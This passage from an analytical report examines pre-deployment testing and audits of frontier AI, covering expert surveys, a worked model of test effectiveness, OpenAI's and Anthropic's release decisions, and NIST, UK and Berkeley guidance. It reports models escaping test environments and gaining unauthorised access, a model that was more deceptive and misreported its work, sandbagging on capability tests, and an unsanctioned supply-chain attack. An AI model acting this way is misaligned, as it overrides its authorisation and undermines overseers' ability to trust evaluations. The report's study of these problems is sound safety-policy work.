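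| Practice | Mean agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 |
| External red teams before deployment | 1.8 |
| Continued evaluation after deployment | 1.7 |
| Third-party audits of governance | 1.3 |
| Internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Treating significant updates like new models | 1.1 |
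| Treating internal use like external release | 1.0 |

Support was strongest for checking a new model before its public release. It was weaker for examining the company itself, reassessing a model after an update, and assessing a model before staff use it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that third-party governance audits may have scored lower partly because fewer people know about them.

They also suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. A respondent could endorse "third-party model audits" without deciding who would pay for them, what the auditor would see or what would happen after a bad result. Respondents also didn't have to choose between practices, so a high score doesn't mean they would fund an audit before, say, better security.

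The Uuk survey came closer to addressing effectiveness. Respondents rated whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. The survey approached 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seventy-six (25%) completed it, and another 29 started but did not finish.

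Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% of respondents agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, and 63% to 83% for outside review of how a company runs its own dangerous-capability tests. Incident reporting did slightly better than any of these, at 70% to 91%. When respondents each picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, almost two thirds included third-party audits.

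Whistleblower protection also did well, at 66% to 75%, although only 10 of Saeri and colleagues' 831 items covered it. The experts therefore did not simply prefer the measures that frameworks propose most often.

Both surveys measured opinions about measures rather than their observed effects. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These conditions are the most in doubt in practice, and several respondents said that effectiveness depended heavily on them. Only 7.9% of respondents, about six people, worked in industry. Respondents who commented on audits mentioned the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for independent, expert auditors, and some respondents thought audits alone would not be enough for complex or long-term risks.

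More recently, a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, reported by Jefferson Public Radio, found that about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. That September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. The survey and the letter indicate demand for testing, though the letter's signatories were self-selected, and neither is evidence that testing prevents harm.

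### How a test can reduce risk

A test reduces risk, and so counts as a mitigation, when a bad result changes what somebody does, for instance when the company holds the model back, adds safeguards or retrains it. The test itself only measures risk and leaves the model as dangerous as it was before.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The company's test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the company holds back 80% of the models flagged.

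Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 60 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones. The company holds back 80% of the flagged models in each group, or 48 dangerous models and 72 safe ones. It releases the other 12 flagged dangerous models, plus the 40 that the test missed. That makes 52 out of 1,000, so the chance of releasing a dangerous model has fallen from 10% to 5.2%.

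Of the 850 models that pass the test, 40 are dangerous, so a model that passes still has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous.

In general, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is p × (1 − s × h), where p is the chance that the model is dangerous before testing, s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and h is the share of flagged models that the company holds back. The quality of the test and the company's response to it affect this chance equally. In the table, s and h vary while p stays at 10%.

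| Dangerous models caught | Flagged models held back | Chance of releasing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 80% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 80% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 5.0% |

A perfect test at a company that acts on half the results does about as much good as the mediocre test in the example. If the company never acts on the results, even a perfect test achieves nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two new state laws on AI evaluators, has warned of companies that test for show, to reassure the public, according to Jefferson Public Radio. In the formula, h is close to zero for such companies.

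False alarms affect whether a company will keep acting on test results, although the formula doesn't include them. In the example, 72 of the 120 models held back are safe. Managers who know this can reasonably argue for overruling the test, and h falls each time they overrule it.

A test can leave people worse off if a company drops other precautions when a model passes. Suppose that safeguards would make half of all dangerous models safe to release. A company that skips testing and puts safeguards on every model has a 5% chance of releasing a model that is still dangerous. A second company uses the test that catches 60% of dangerous models, and releases every model but adds safeguards only to those the test flags. Of every 1,000 models, it releases the 40 dangerous ones that the test missed and 30 of the 60 it caught that are still dangerous with safeguards, a chance of 7%. The second company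 safeguards 850 fewer models but takes a higher risk. Policies that require stronger safeguards only above a capability threshold have the same structure, although their developers usually keep some basic safeguards on every model.

Testing can also add risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after somebody mistakenly gave them an internet connection. A full account of testing's benefits would subtract such harms.

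The two surveys' lists of practices cover few of the quantities in the example. The Schuett list includes publishing how much risk a company is willing to take and why it accepts the risk that remains after an assessment. One respondent suggested that companies should publicly predict how often harmful incidents will occur, which comes close to stating p. The Uuk list includes red lines set by a third party, with an immediate halt when a model crosses one, which amounts to fixing h at 100%. Its risk assessments need only "inform deployment decisions", which is compatible with any value of h. Neither list includes reporting what share of dangerous models a test would catch, how often it flags safe ones, or how likely a model that passes is to be dangerous.

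### From a test result to a decision

Test results changed a release decision in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

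The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but Jain said the gains were not enough. OpenAI dropped a product with commercial advantages because of its alignment results. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

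One such case shows that a company's own test can stop a release even when the company is free to ignore the result. It doesn't show how much harm the test prevented, because a company that withholds a model never learns what the model would have done in public, and most of the models held back in the worked example were safe. Outsiders also can't work out h from this case, because they don't know how many models with poor results OpenAI has released.

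OpenAI had also acted on a less definite result the month before. After internal evaluations of an upcoming model called Astra, it said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the threshold named in its safety framework. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Treating uncertainty as a reason for caution, as OpenAI did here, catches more dangerous models but also produces more false alarms. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so the rule that made the result matter was about to change.

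The link between a test result and the decision based on it can weaken, as it did at Anthropic. The company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy said it would apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied a pause if the protection wasn't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment in February 2026.

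Inconclusive tests were part of the reason. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said that capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In unclear cases the company had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, including a set it activated in May 2025.

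Competition was the other main reason. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The simple formula has separate numbers for the test's accuracy and the company's response, but a rule that requires the company to hold back every flagged model may lead the people who interpret the test to flag fewer models. If a strict rule raised h from 80% to 100% but lowered the share of dangerous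 models caught from 60% to 40%, the chance of releasing one would rise from 5.2% to 6%.

People disagree about how firm the old commitment was. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily have thought it was binding itself. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, but they expect that removing the commitment will make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. Even so, they prefer openness about the constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

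Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports, which must assess the overall level of risk. Such an assessment is closer to the 5.2% in the example than anything in the two surveys' lists. But the company can still go ahead even if the assessed risk is too high.

Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the commitment. In version 3.1 of the policy, in April 2026, it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety or security incident had triggered it. The company will decide for itself whether progress by January is satisfactory, and may extend the delay if it is not.

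## What government guidance and standards profiles ask tests to cover

Saeri and colleagues counted 831 mitigations, 453 of which came from three voluntary guidance documents by the US standards agency NIST, the UK government and a group at the University of California, Berkeley. A company following the documents' advice on testing would need to know which risks to test for, what to test, when to test, who should do it, and what to do about a bad result.

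### Who wrote the guidance, and where it stands now

NIST's general framework for AI risk management dates from January 2023 and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) adapts it to models that produce text, images and other content. The public working group that informed the profile kept to four topics: governance, tracing where content came from, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure. The profile contributed more items to the count than any other document, and testing was one of its four main topics, which probably explains part of testing's high total.

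President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the profile. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but Dhiman (2026) reports in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that NIST's guidance remains in force and widely used, and that NIST is revising the 2023 framework.

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* five days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The document offers the few companies at the frontier a "potential menu" of nine groups of safety practices. Leading companies had already committed to six of the nine in July 2023. The government stressed that adoption was voluntary and that some practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. It thanked the Future of Life Institute, which produced another of the 13 counted frameworks, for contributing.

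The government called the paper a snapshot that would need regular updates. Britain has since set up its own testing body, which took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025 and has tested several companies' models before release. The institute says its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post on the practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. This post is the nearest thing to a successor to the 2023 paper.

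*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's 2023 framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 for companies that develop large general-purpose models. Version 1.1, from January 2025, also includes actions from NIST's generative AI profile. Some of the 80 items that Saeri and colleagues took from the Berkeley profile may therefore repeat items they had already taken from NIST. This is uncertain because they date the document to 2024, which matches neither version 1.0 (2023) nor version 1.1. The Berkeley group published new profiles for general-purpose AI and for AI agents in 2026.

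### How NIST connects actions to risks

NIST lists twelve risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; confident falsehoods; violent or hateful content; privacy leaks; environmental damage; harmful bias; unhealthy relationships between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance; misinformation; cyberattacks; infringement of intellectual property; obscene or abusive images; and inadequately checked components from suppliers. It suggests more than 200 actions to address them. Each action has a code, a short instruction and tags for the risks it addresses, so a reader can find the actions on weapons by searching for the CBRN tag.

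One central testing action, GV-1.3-003, begins "Establish a test plan and response policy, before developing highly capable models", so that the company can periodically evaluate whether the model may misuse CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. The company thus needs to plan the tests and its response to the results before development starts, which is earlier than most calls for pre-deployment testing require.

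Much of the wording is loose, however. NIST doesn't define "highly capable", so each company decides for itself whether the action applies. "Periodically" could mean every week or every year. NIST also asks whether the model "may misuse" information, although its own description of the risk concerns malicious people who use a model. One team could therefore measure how much the model helps an amateur who wants to make a pathogen, while another tests whether the model would take harmful steps on its own. NIST doesn't specify what the response policy should contain, either.

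MS-2.7-007 is more concrete. NIST suggests red-teaming to test how well a system resists several kinds of abuse and attack. People may use the system against others, for instance to write malicious code or more convincing phishing emails. They may also attack the system itself, either through prompt injection, which means feeding it text that makes it behave in unintended ways, or through older techniques against machine-learning models, such as poisoning the training data or extracting a copy of the model. A red team could build a work plan from this list, but it would still have to decide how skilled its attackers should be, how long they should have, and what rate of successful attacks would count as a failure.

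Choices like these can greatly change a test's result. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) give the example of personal data leakage, which they match to NIST's privacy risk. They work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, so they have an interest in showing that existing frameworks leave gaps. But their figures come from an earlier public benchmark, in which researchers put email addresses into the text they gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 and counted how often the model revealed them. The model never revealed an address when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, but it did so in 51% of trials with one example and 84% with three. A company could report 0% or 84% for the same model, and either test would fit NIST's suggestion to red-team for the disclosure of personal information.

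### Proven risks and future ones

NIST considered only risks for which evidence existed in mid-2024 and left out "speculative" risks that might arise in more advanced systems. Loss of control over an AI system is not among the twelve risks it lists. Even on weapons, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. That evidence is now dated, and by February 2026 Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from its own models was low.

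The year before, the UK government had taken a broader view and wanted risk assessments to cover every plausible and consequential risk, including unlikely ones that could do severe harm. Its list for model evaluations covers dangerous capabilities, controllability, societal harms such as discrimination, and security. The dangerous capabilities include hacking, deception, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

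Controllability concerns whether a model tends to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. The government's example, a model that can copy itself to other computers and run there, describes an ability rather than a tendency. A model might be able to copy itself and never try, so a company would need separate tests for what the model can do and what it is inclined to do.

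Barrett and colleagues are more specific than NIST about severe risks. The factors they say could make harm significant, severe or catastrophic include loss of understanding and control of a system, harmful manipulation, and correlated failures, in which many uses of the same model go wrong together. Version 1.1 also adds material on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous capabilities).

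Sandbagging lowers the share of dangerous models that any capability test catches, and a developer who sees only the low scores may not notice it. It appears by name in neither NIST's twelve risks nor the UK government's list for model evaluations, although the UK list includes deception.

Some risks have no good test yet. NIST and Barrett and colleagues both ask companies to track these risks, and NIST also asks companies to explain why they cannot measure them.

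### Models, systems, data and companies

Unlike NIST's guidance, which is mostly about systems, the Berkeley profile is mostly about models. In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues changed most mentions of "general purpose AI systems" to "GPAI/foundation models" because their advice is mainly for the developer of the underlying model and less for businesses that build products on it.

The UK government wanted outside evaluators to study every component of a deployed system where possible, including moderation filters and plug-ins for browsing the web or running code. It pointed out that a red team with access to only some components cannot find all the flaws in the system's defences.

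Checks on the company itself are much rarer. NIST names "auditing and assessment" in a general list of governance tools, but only one of its suggested actions uses the word "auditing", where it refers to software that traces the origin of AI-generated data. The UK government suggested that outsiders verify whether a company follows its own risk policy as intended, and gave independent audits as an example. Barrett and colleagues include independent auditing in their minimum steps, but only as one example in a list of controls to use "as appropriate".

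The UK government used "audit" mainly for the inspection of training data. Before training a model, the company would search its datasets for information that could make the model more dangerous, such as instructions for making weapons. It would also look for private information, biases, misinformation, and harmful material such as child sexual abuse images. Automated filters would screen most of the data, and people would check the results. Outside specialists would help find dangers that staff might not recognise. For example, a biosecurity expert could spot a harmless-looking passage that is useful for making a biological weapon. The government also wanted companies to inspect the data that customers use to fine-tune models.

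A company can audit its training data before the model exists, when there is no behaviour to test. If evaluators later discover a dangerous ability, the audit can also help explain where it came from. The government acknowledged that a model may work out information that the company removed from its training data, so a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a safe model.

Most of this work would not count as an audit as accountants use the word, because the company examines its own data and uses the findings in its own risk assessment. The government also asked companies to invite outside inspection. To protect trade secrets and privacy, it suggested they could give auditors synthetic datasets with the sensitive information removed. An auditor who saw only synthetic data would find it hard to confirm what the company had trained on.

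### When to test

The UK government's schedule is the most detailed of the three. Under it, a company evaluates earlier or similar models before training a new one, to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. During training, it tests the model at preset checkpoints and may pause or adjust the training if the results are worse than it predicted. Between training and release, it runs extensive tests in proportion to the risk. After release, it tests again at regular intervals, especially when a major update has made earlier results obsolete. Businesses that put the model into their own products run further tests for their own setting.

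The government also described internal use as small-scale deployment, public release through a programming interface as large-scale deployment, and publication of the model's weights as irreversible deployment. It advised companies to start with the small and reversible forms. Under this definition, a test would be hard to call "pre-deployment" if the company's own engineers were already using the model.

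NIST asks for evaluations before deployment "and on an ongoing basis", and for adversarial testing at regular intervals, but doesn't say how long the intervals should be. Barrett and colleagues' minimum steps require a company to update its risk assessment whenever it makes a go/no-go decision, especially about a major stage of development or a major investment. NIST's go/no-go thresholds apply to deployment approval. Barrett and colleagues' rule can therefore take effect earlier, before a company has paid for an expensive training run and has a strong reason to want the model released.

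### Who should test, and with what access

NIST sets a low bar for independence in structured feedback exercises, which include red-teaming. In Action MS-1.3-003, it asks companies to verify that the people who conduct these exercises are "not directly involved in system development tasks for the same GAI model". An engineer from another team at the company would qualify, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch probably would too, because managing a product is not directly a development task. In other actions, NIST calls for external or independent evaluations, and in one it asks that their rigour be proportional to the risks.

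NIST distinguishes between red teams made up of members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, and people working alongside AI models. Members of the public bring varied experience and work best in large groups. Experts suit specialised fields such as medicine or cybersecurity, and they can check or improve the prompts that members of the public write.

The UK government was far more precise, asking companies to give external evaluators enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model securely, and a version without safety mitigations. Testing that version shows what a user could do after getting round the safeguards, or a thief with a stolen copy. The government also asked companies to let evaluators see families of related models, which help them forecast how abilities will grow, and discuss their results unless the information is proprietary or dangerous.

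METR had lacked several of these things in its early trial of GPT-4, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center. The government thanked the Center, among other organisations, for contributing to the paper.

The government also suggested that companies report, at release, how much time and money went into the evaluations, how expert and independent the evaluators were, what access they had, and what limitations the company expected the tests to have. Readers could use those details to judge how far to trust a reassuring result. The paper is vaguer about who should choose and pay the evaluators, as it recommends only relationships that minimise conflicts of interest "as far as practically possible".

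Barrett and colleagues argue that whoever in the supply chain has the information or ability to assess a risk, or much more of it than the others, should be responsible for assessing it. This makes it harder for a developer to leave dangerous-capability tests to a customer who can access the model only through an API. They also allow companies to leave sensitive details, such as security vulnerabilities, out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. Their minimum steps are no more specific than NIST's guidance about how independent those auditors should be.

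### What should follow a bad result

In separate actions, NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for deployment decisions, without giving any numbers, and having testers share their results with the people who approve releases. Under its guidance, a company should reduce, transfer or avoid any risk that exceeds its tolerance, and have a plan to halt the development or deployment of any system whose risk is unacceptable. The process is sensible, but the company sets its own tolerance, and having a plan to halt is a weaker requirement than halting.

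The tags also make it easy to miss part of the process. NIST gives the action on sharing results with decision-makers only one tag, for relationships between people and AI systems. A company that collected only the actions tagged CBRN would find the test plan, the thresholds and the plan to halt, but would miss the advice to share the results with the people who decide on the release.

Barrett and colleagues set clearer priorities than NIST, which doesn't rank its 200 or so suggestions. Their Berkeley profile names nine steps as the minimum expected of anyone who uses it. One is to set thresholds in advance that rule out unacceptable risks. As an example, the Berkeley profile quotes NIST's 2023 framework, under which development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed" if, among other things, catastrophic risks are present. That general framework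 is older than NIST's generative AI profile but responds more firmly to danger. NIST considers that the two apply together, but someone who read only the generative AI profile would find the plan and not the statement that work should stop.

The UK government went furthest in asking companies to decide in advance how they would respond when a model reached a risk threshold. It asked them to define each threshold through "specific, testable observations", precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it, and that an auditor could use it as a criterion. For each threshold, the company would commit to particular mitigations, put them in place when a model reached the threshold, and then assess the remaining risk. It would prepare to pause training or reduce customers' access if the mitigations were not ready in time. It would also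 inform the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment.

The company still writes the thresholds and chooses the mitigations, and voluntary guidance doesn't prevent it from changing them. Anthropic's first safety policy worked in much the same way until the company dropped its implied commitment to pause.

### Doubts about the tests themselves

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model has crossed it. The UK government thought it unlikely that any set of testable observations would detect all the identified risks reliably enough, because the science of evaluation was so new. It recommended cautious thresholds and a wider range of evidence, including expert forecasts and unexpected findings from open-ended exploration. Many properties of models had no accepted test, and it was unclear how well the existing tests predicted real behaviour.

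NIST was just as frank nine months later, warning in an appendix that current pre-deployment tests "may be inadequate, non-systematically applied" or a poor match for the setting where people will use the system. A model that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable in that profession, because the exam was designed for humans. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards may uncover particular failures without systematically measuring the model's reliability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use, since small changes in a prompt can change the answer and people use the same system in very different ways. Effects on politics, the economy or society as a whole are even harder to estimate.

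NIST, the largest single source of items in the count, recommends pre-deployment testing partly as a measure organisations may use until more rigorous methods exist. It also recommends running field tests with realistic users and analysing red-team findings further before basing decisions on them.

The share of dangerous models that a test would miss would show how serious these weaknesses are. For other tools, NIST asks for false positive and false negative rates in tracing the origin of content, and the UK government suggested estimating how often filters block harmless requests. Their advice on tests of dangerous capabilities is weaker. NIST has an action on measurement error in pre-deployment tests that asks for evidence that a metric measures what it is supposed to, but tags it for falsehoods, misinformation and bias, not for weapons or cyberattacks. The UK government came closest to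 asking for the share of missed models when it suggested that companies report the expected limitations of their evaluations, though a company could satisfy this with a paragraph of general caveats.

### AI agents

All three documents predate the wide use of AI agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and carry out long chains of actions with little human involvement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks with their own list of risks and recorded whether each framework had a close match, a weaker match or none. Twelve frameworks had a close match for bias and fairness, but only five had one for agents. The EU's AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework had weaker matches for agents, and the other 11 frameworks, including NIST's generative AI profile, had none.

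Three of the five close matches are frameworks written specifically for agents. AIUC-1 is a certification standard that combines checks on a company's controls with independent technical tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile extends NIST's 2023 framework with levels of autonomy, risks from tool use, and rules on who is accountable when one agent delegates to another. OWASP, a software security organisation, lists ten risks, including hijacked goals and poisoned memory.

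The other two are general catalogues. IBM's AI Risk Atlas has a section on agents, and AIR 2024 lists 314 risks drawn from government rules and company policies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that only IBM's atlas and the purpose-built frameworks cover agents directly, and that all of these date from 2025 or later. However, their own table also gives AIR 2024 a close match, and they don't explain why. The pattern still seems real, with at least this one exception.

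A close match can also mean little, because a framework needs to match only one risk in a category to be rated one. Eticas's staff made the comparisons by hand and consider them tentative. Dhiman compared NIST's framework with the AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and likewise found a widening gap between all three and AI agents.

The missing tests would cover cases where an agent with permission to delete files interprets an instruction too broadly, or where several agents with conflicting goals together do something that none of them was set up to do. A test that sends a model one question and grades the answer would reveal neither problem. NIST mentions "autonomous agents" in one suggested action, but only in a list of security threats that also includes reverse engineering and model theft.

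Neither the UK paper nor the Berkeley profile was among the 18 frameworks. The UK government anticipated part of the problem by suggesting a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plug-ins, and tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. The Berkeley profile lists agents as a topic for future versions.

NIST's information security risk covers people who attack with the help of AI and people who attack AI systems. A company could test carefully for both without testing whether its model would start an attack that nobody had requested. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an investigation into why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other software depends on.

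The table gives brief answers to the five questions for each document.

| Question | NIST | UK government | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Twelve, all with evidence by 2024 | Dangerous capabilities, controllability, societal harms, security | Foreseeable misuse and severe harm, including loss of control |
| What is tested? | Mostly systems | Models, whole systems and training data, with some checks on the company | Mostly models |
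| When? | Before deployment and regularly afterwards; planning starts before development | Before, during and after training, and after release | At major go/no-go decisions and throughout the model's life |
| By whom? | Staff outside the development team, or outsiders | The company, plus independent evaluators with extensive access | Whoever is best placed to assess the risk, with independent auditing "as appropriate" |
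| What follows a bad result? | Action on risks above the company's own tolerance, and a plan to halt | Safeguards agreed in advance, readiness to pause, and notice to the government | No go-ahead for risks above thresholds that the company sets |

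## What research and civil-society frameworks ask tests and audits to cover

Researchers and civil-society groups wrote six more of the 13 counted frameworks. They wrote for different readers, so the frameworks differ on which risks to test for, what to examine, when to test, who should do it and what should follow a bad result.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) was written for companies that build frontier AI. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates those companies' safety policies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who draft technical standards, released into the public domain so that they could copy from it freely. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) was written for ordinary businesses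 that use AI. All three writers work at Credo AI, which develops AI governance software. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) was written for lawmakers.

The last two appear in regular editions, and the count used early ones. The latest editions are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine companies, and the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the science for governments.

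### Safeguards matched to test scores

Campos and colleagues compared AI companies' safety policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They were especially concerned that no company had stated how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall behind.

Their framework starts from that limit, which they call the risk tolerance. One example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The company then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for instance how often users get past them each month. Once a model's score reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level.

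In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, requires a particular level of information security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

Choosing any two of the tolerance, the model's score and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safeguards would create an 8% yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and that the tolerance is 1%. If risk falls in proportion to the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards stop, they have to stop 87.5% of them. For a stronger model with a 20% risk, they have to stop 95%. A company whose best safeguards stop only 90% would face a 2% risk from the stronger model. To stay within its tolerance, it would have to keep to models whose risk without safeguards is 10% or less.

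Measuring the safeguards therefore matters as much as measuring the model. If the company believes it stops 95% of dangerous requests to the stronger model but stops only 90%, it runs twice the risk it meant to accept.

The hardest step is working out how much real-world harm a test score implies. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts. For example, experts might judge which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test, and its scores would have a practical meaning that ordinary benchmark scores lack. That meaning would depend on the experts' judgement, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to link test scores to real-world harm. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that there was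 still no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

Campos and colleagues say that if the safeguards fall short, development "must be put on hold" until they improve. This requirement is firmer than the plan to halt in NIST's profile or the readiness to pause in the UK government's paper. NIST also lets a company transfer a risk to someone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which also compares AI safety practice with established risk management, leaves risk transfer out of its definition of mitigation because transfer doesn't reduce the harm itself.

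A company that sets its own risk tolerance could raise it when a halt became inconvenient. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this for aircraft, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Gipiškis and colleagues similarly believe that neither a company's safety engineers nor its managers should decide alone which risks are acceptable.

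Capability tests stop being reassuring once a model can clearly cause serious harm. At that point, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that it won't. In early 2025, no one had demonstrated a method that gave strong guarantees of this for large language models.

### Preparing before training, and auditing the company

Campos and colleagues want a company to do most of its risk management before the final training run, when it has time to build strong security and is under less pressure to meet a release date. Before that run, the company can list known risks, set thresholds, and use trends from earlier models to predict which thresholds the new model will reach.

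Measuring risk indicators comes later, along with open-ended red-teaming to find dangers that nobody predicted. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long texts. A model that learned little about biological weapons in training might still help someone who gave it the right documents, and a company that had planned only for knowledge gained in training would miss this risk.

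The company would repeat its evaluations whenever the computing power used in training had grown by a set amount, and also at fixed intervals to account for new tools and prompting methods. Its testers would have to try as hard as a real attacker might to draw out dangerous abilities.

Outsiders would take part in the red-teaming, and the company would promise not to suppress their findings. Outsiders would also vet the company's evaluation methods and run their own evaluations to check its results. These checks offer some protection against the incentive to avoid declaring that a model has reached a threshold, which Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy.

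Campos and colleagues also want auditors to examine the company itself, because risk management can become "purely performative" without independent checks. An internal audit team would report to a committee of the board, to protect it from pressure by the managers it investigates. External auditors would add technical expertise. Campos and colleagues use the word "auditor" loosely, applying it to outsiders who already do red-teaming and capability evaluations.

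### One control for several risks and rules

A bank that uses a chatbot has different concerns from the company that trained the underlying model. Eisenberg and colleagues list 50 risks to such businesses and to society, including toxic content, leaked data, dependence on a single supplier and AI that pursues its own goals. They also list 42 controls for reducing these risks, which are actions such as restricting access to a system or running a red-team programme. Each control can reduce several risks and help satisfy several laws.

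The red-teaming control is linked to eight risks, the most of any control, while the average is about four. Other controls cover security testing before deployment, continuous security testing, and testing for performance and fairness. A business that faces several related risks can therefore run one testing programme and adjust it to each risk.

Eisenberg and colleagues, for example, link New York City's law on automated hiring tools to their control on fairness testing. Because the law is more specific than the control, a business has to add the task of calculating whether the tool favours some groups of applicants over others. Their example doesn't mention that the law also requires an independent auditor to do this work. A business could add that as another task, but one that followed only the example might do the calculation without an independent auditor.

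When Eisenberg and colleagues compared their controls with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, they found no match for one requirement, that businesses using high-risk AI disclose any algorithmic discrimination they discover. Their list included several kinds of fairness and security testing but no step for reporting what the tests find. None of the controls covered incidents in general, so they added a 42nd that did.

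Eisenberg and colleagues began with more than 100 controls, at least one for each risk, and merged them into about 40 because the same documentation, testing and monitoring kept recurring. The longer list could have added more than twice as many items as the merged one to the count of 831.

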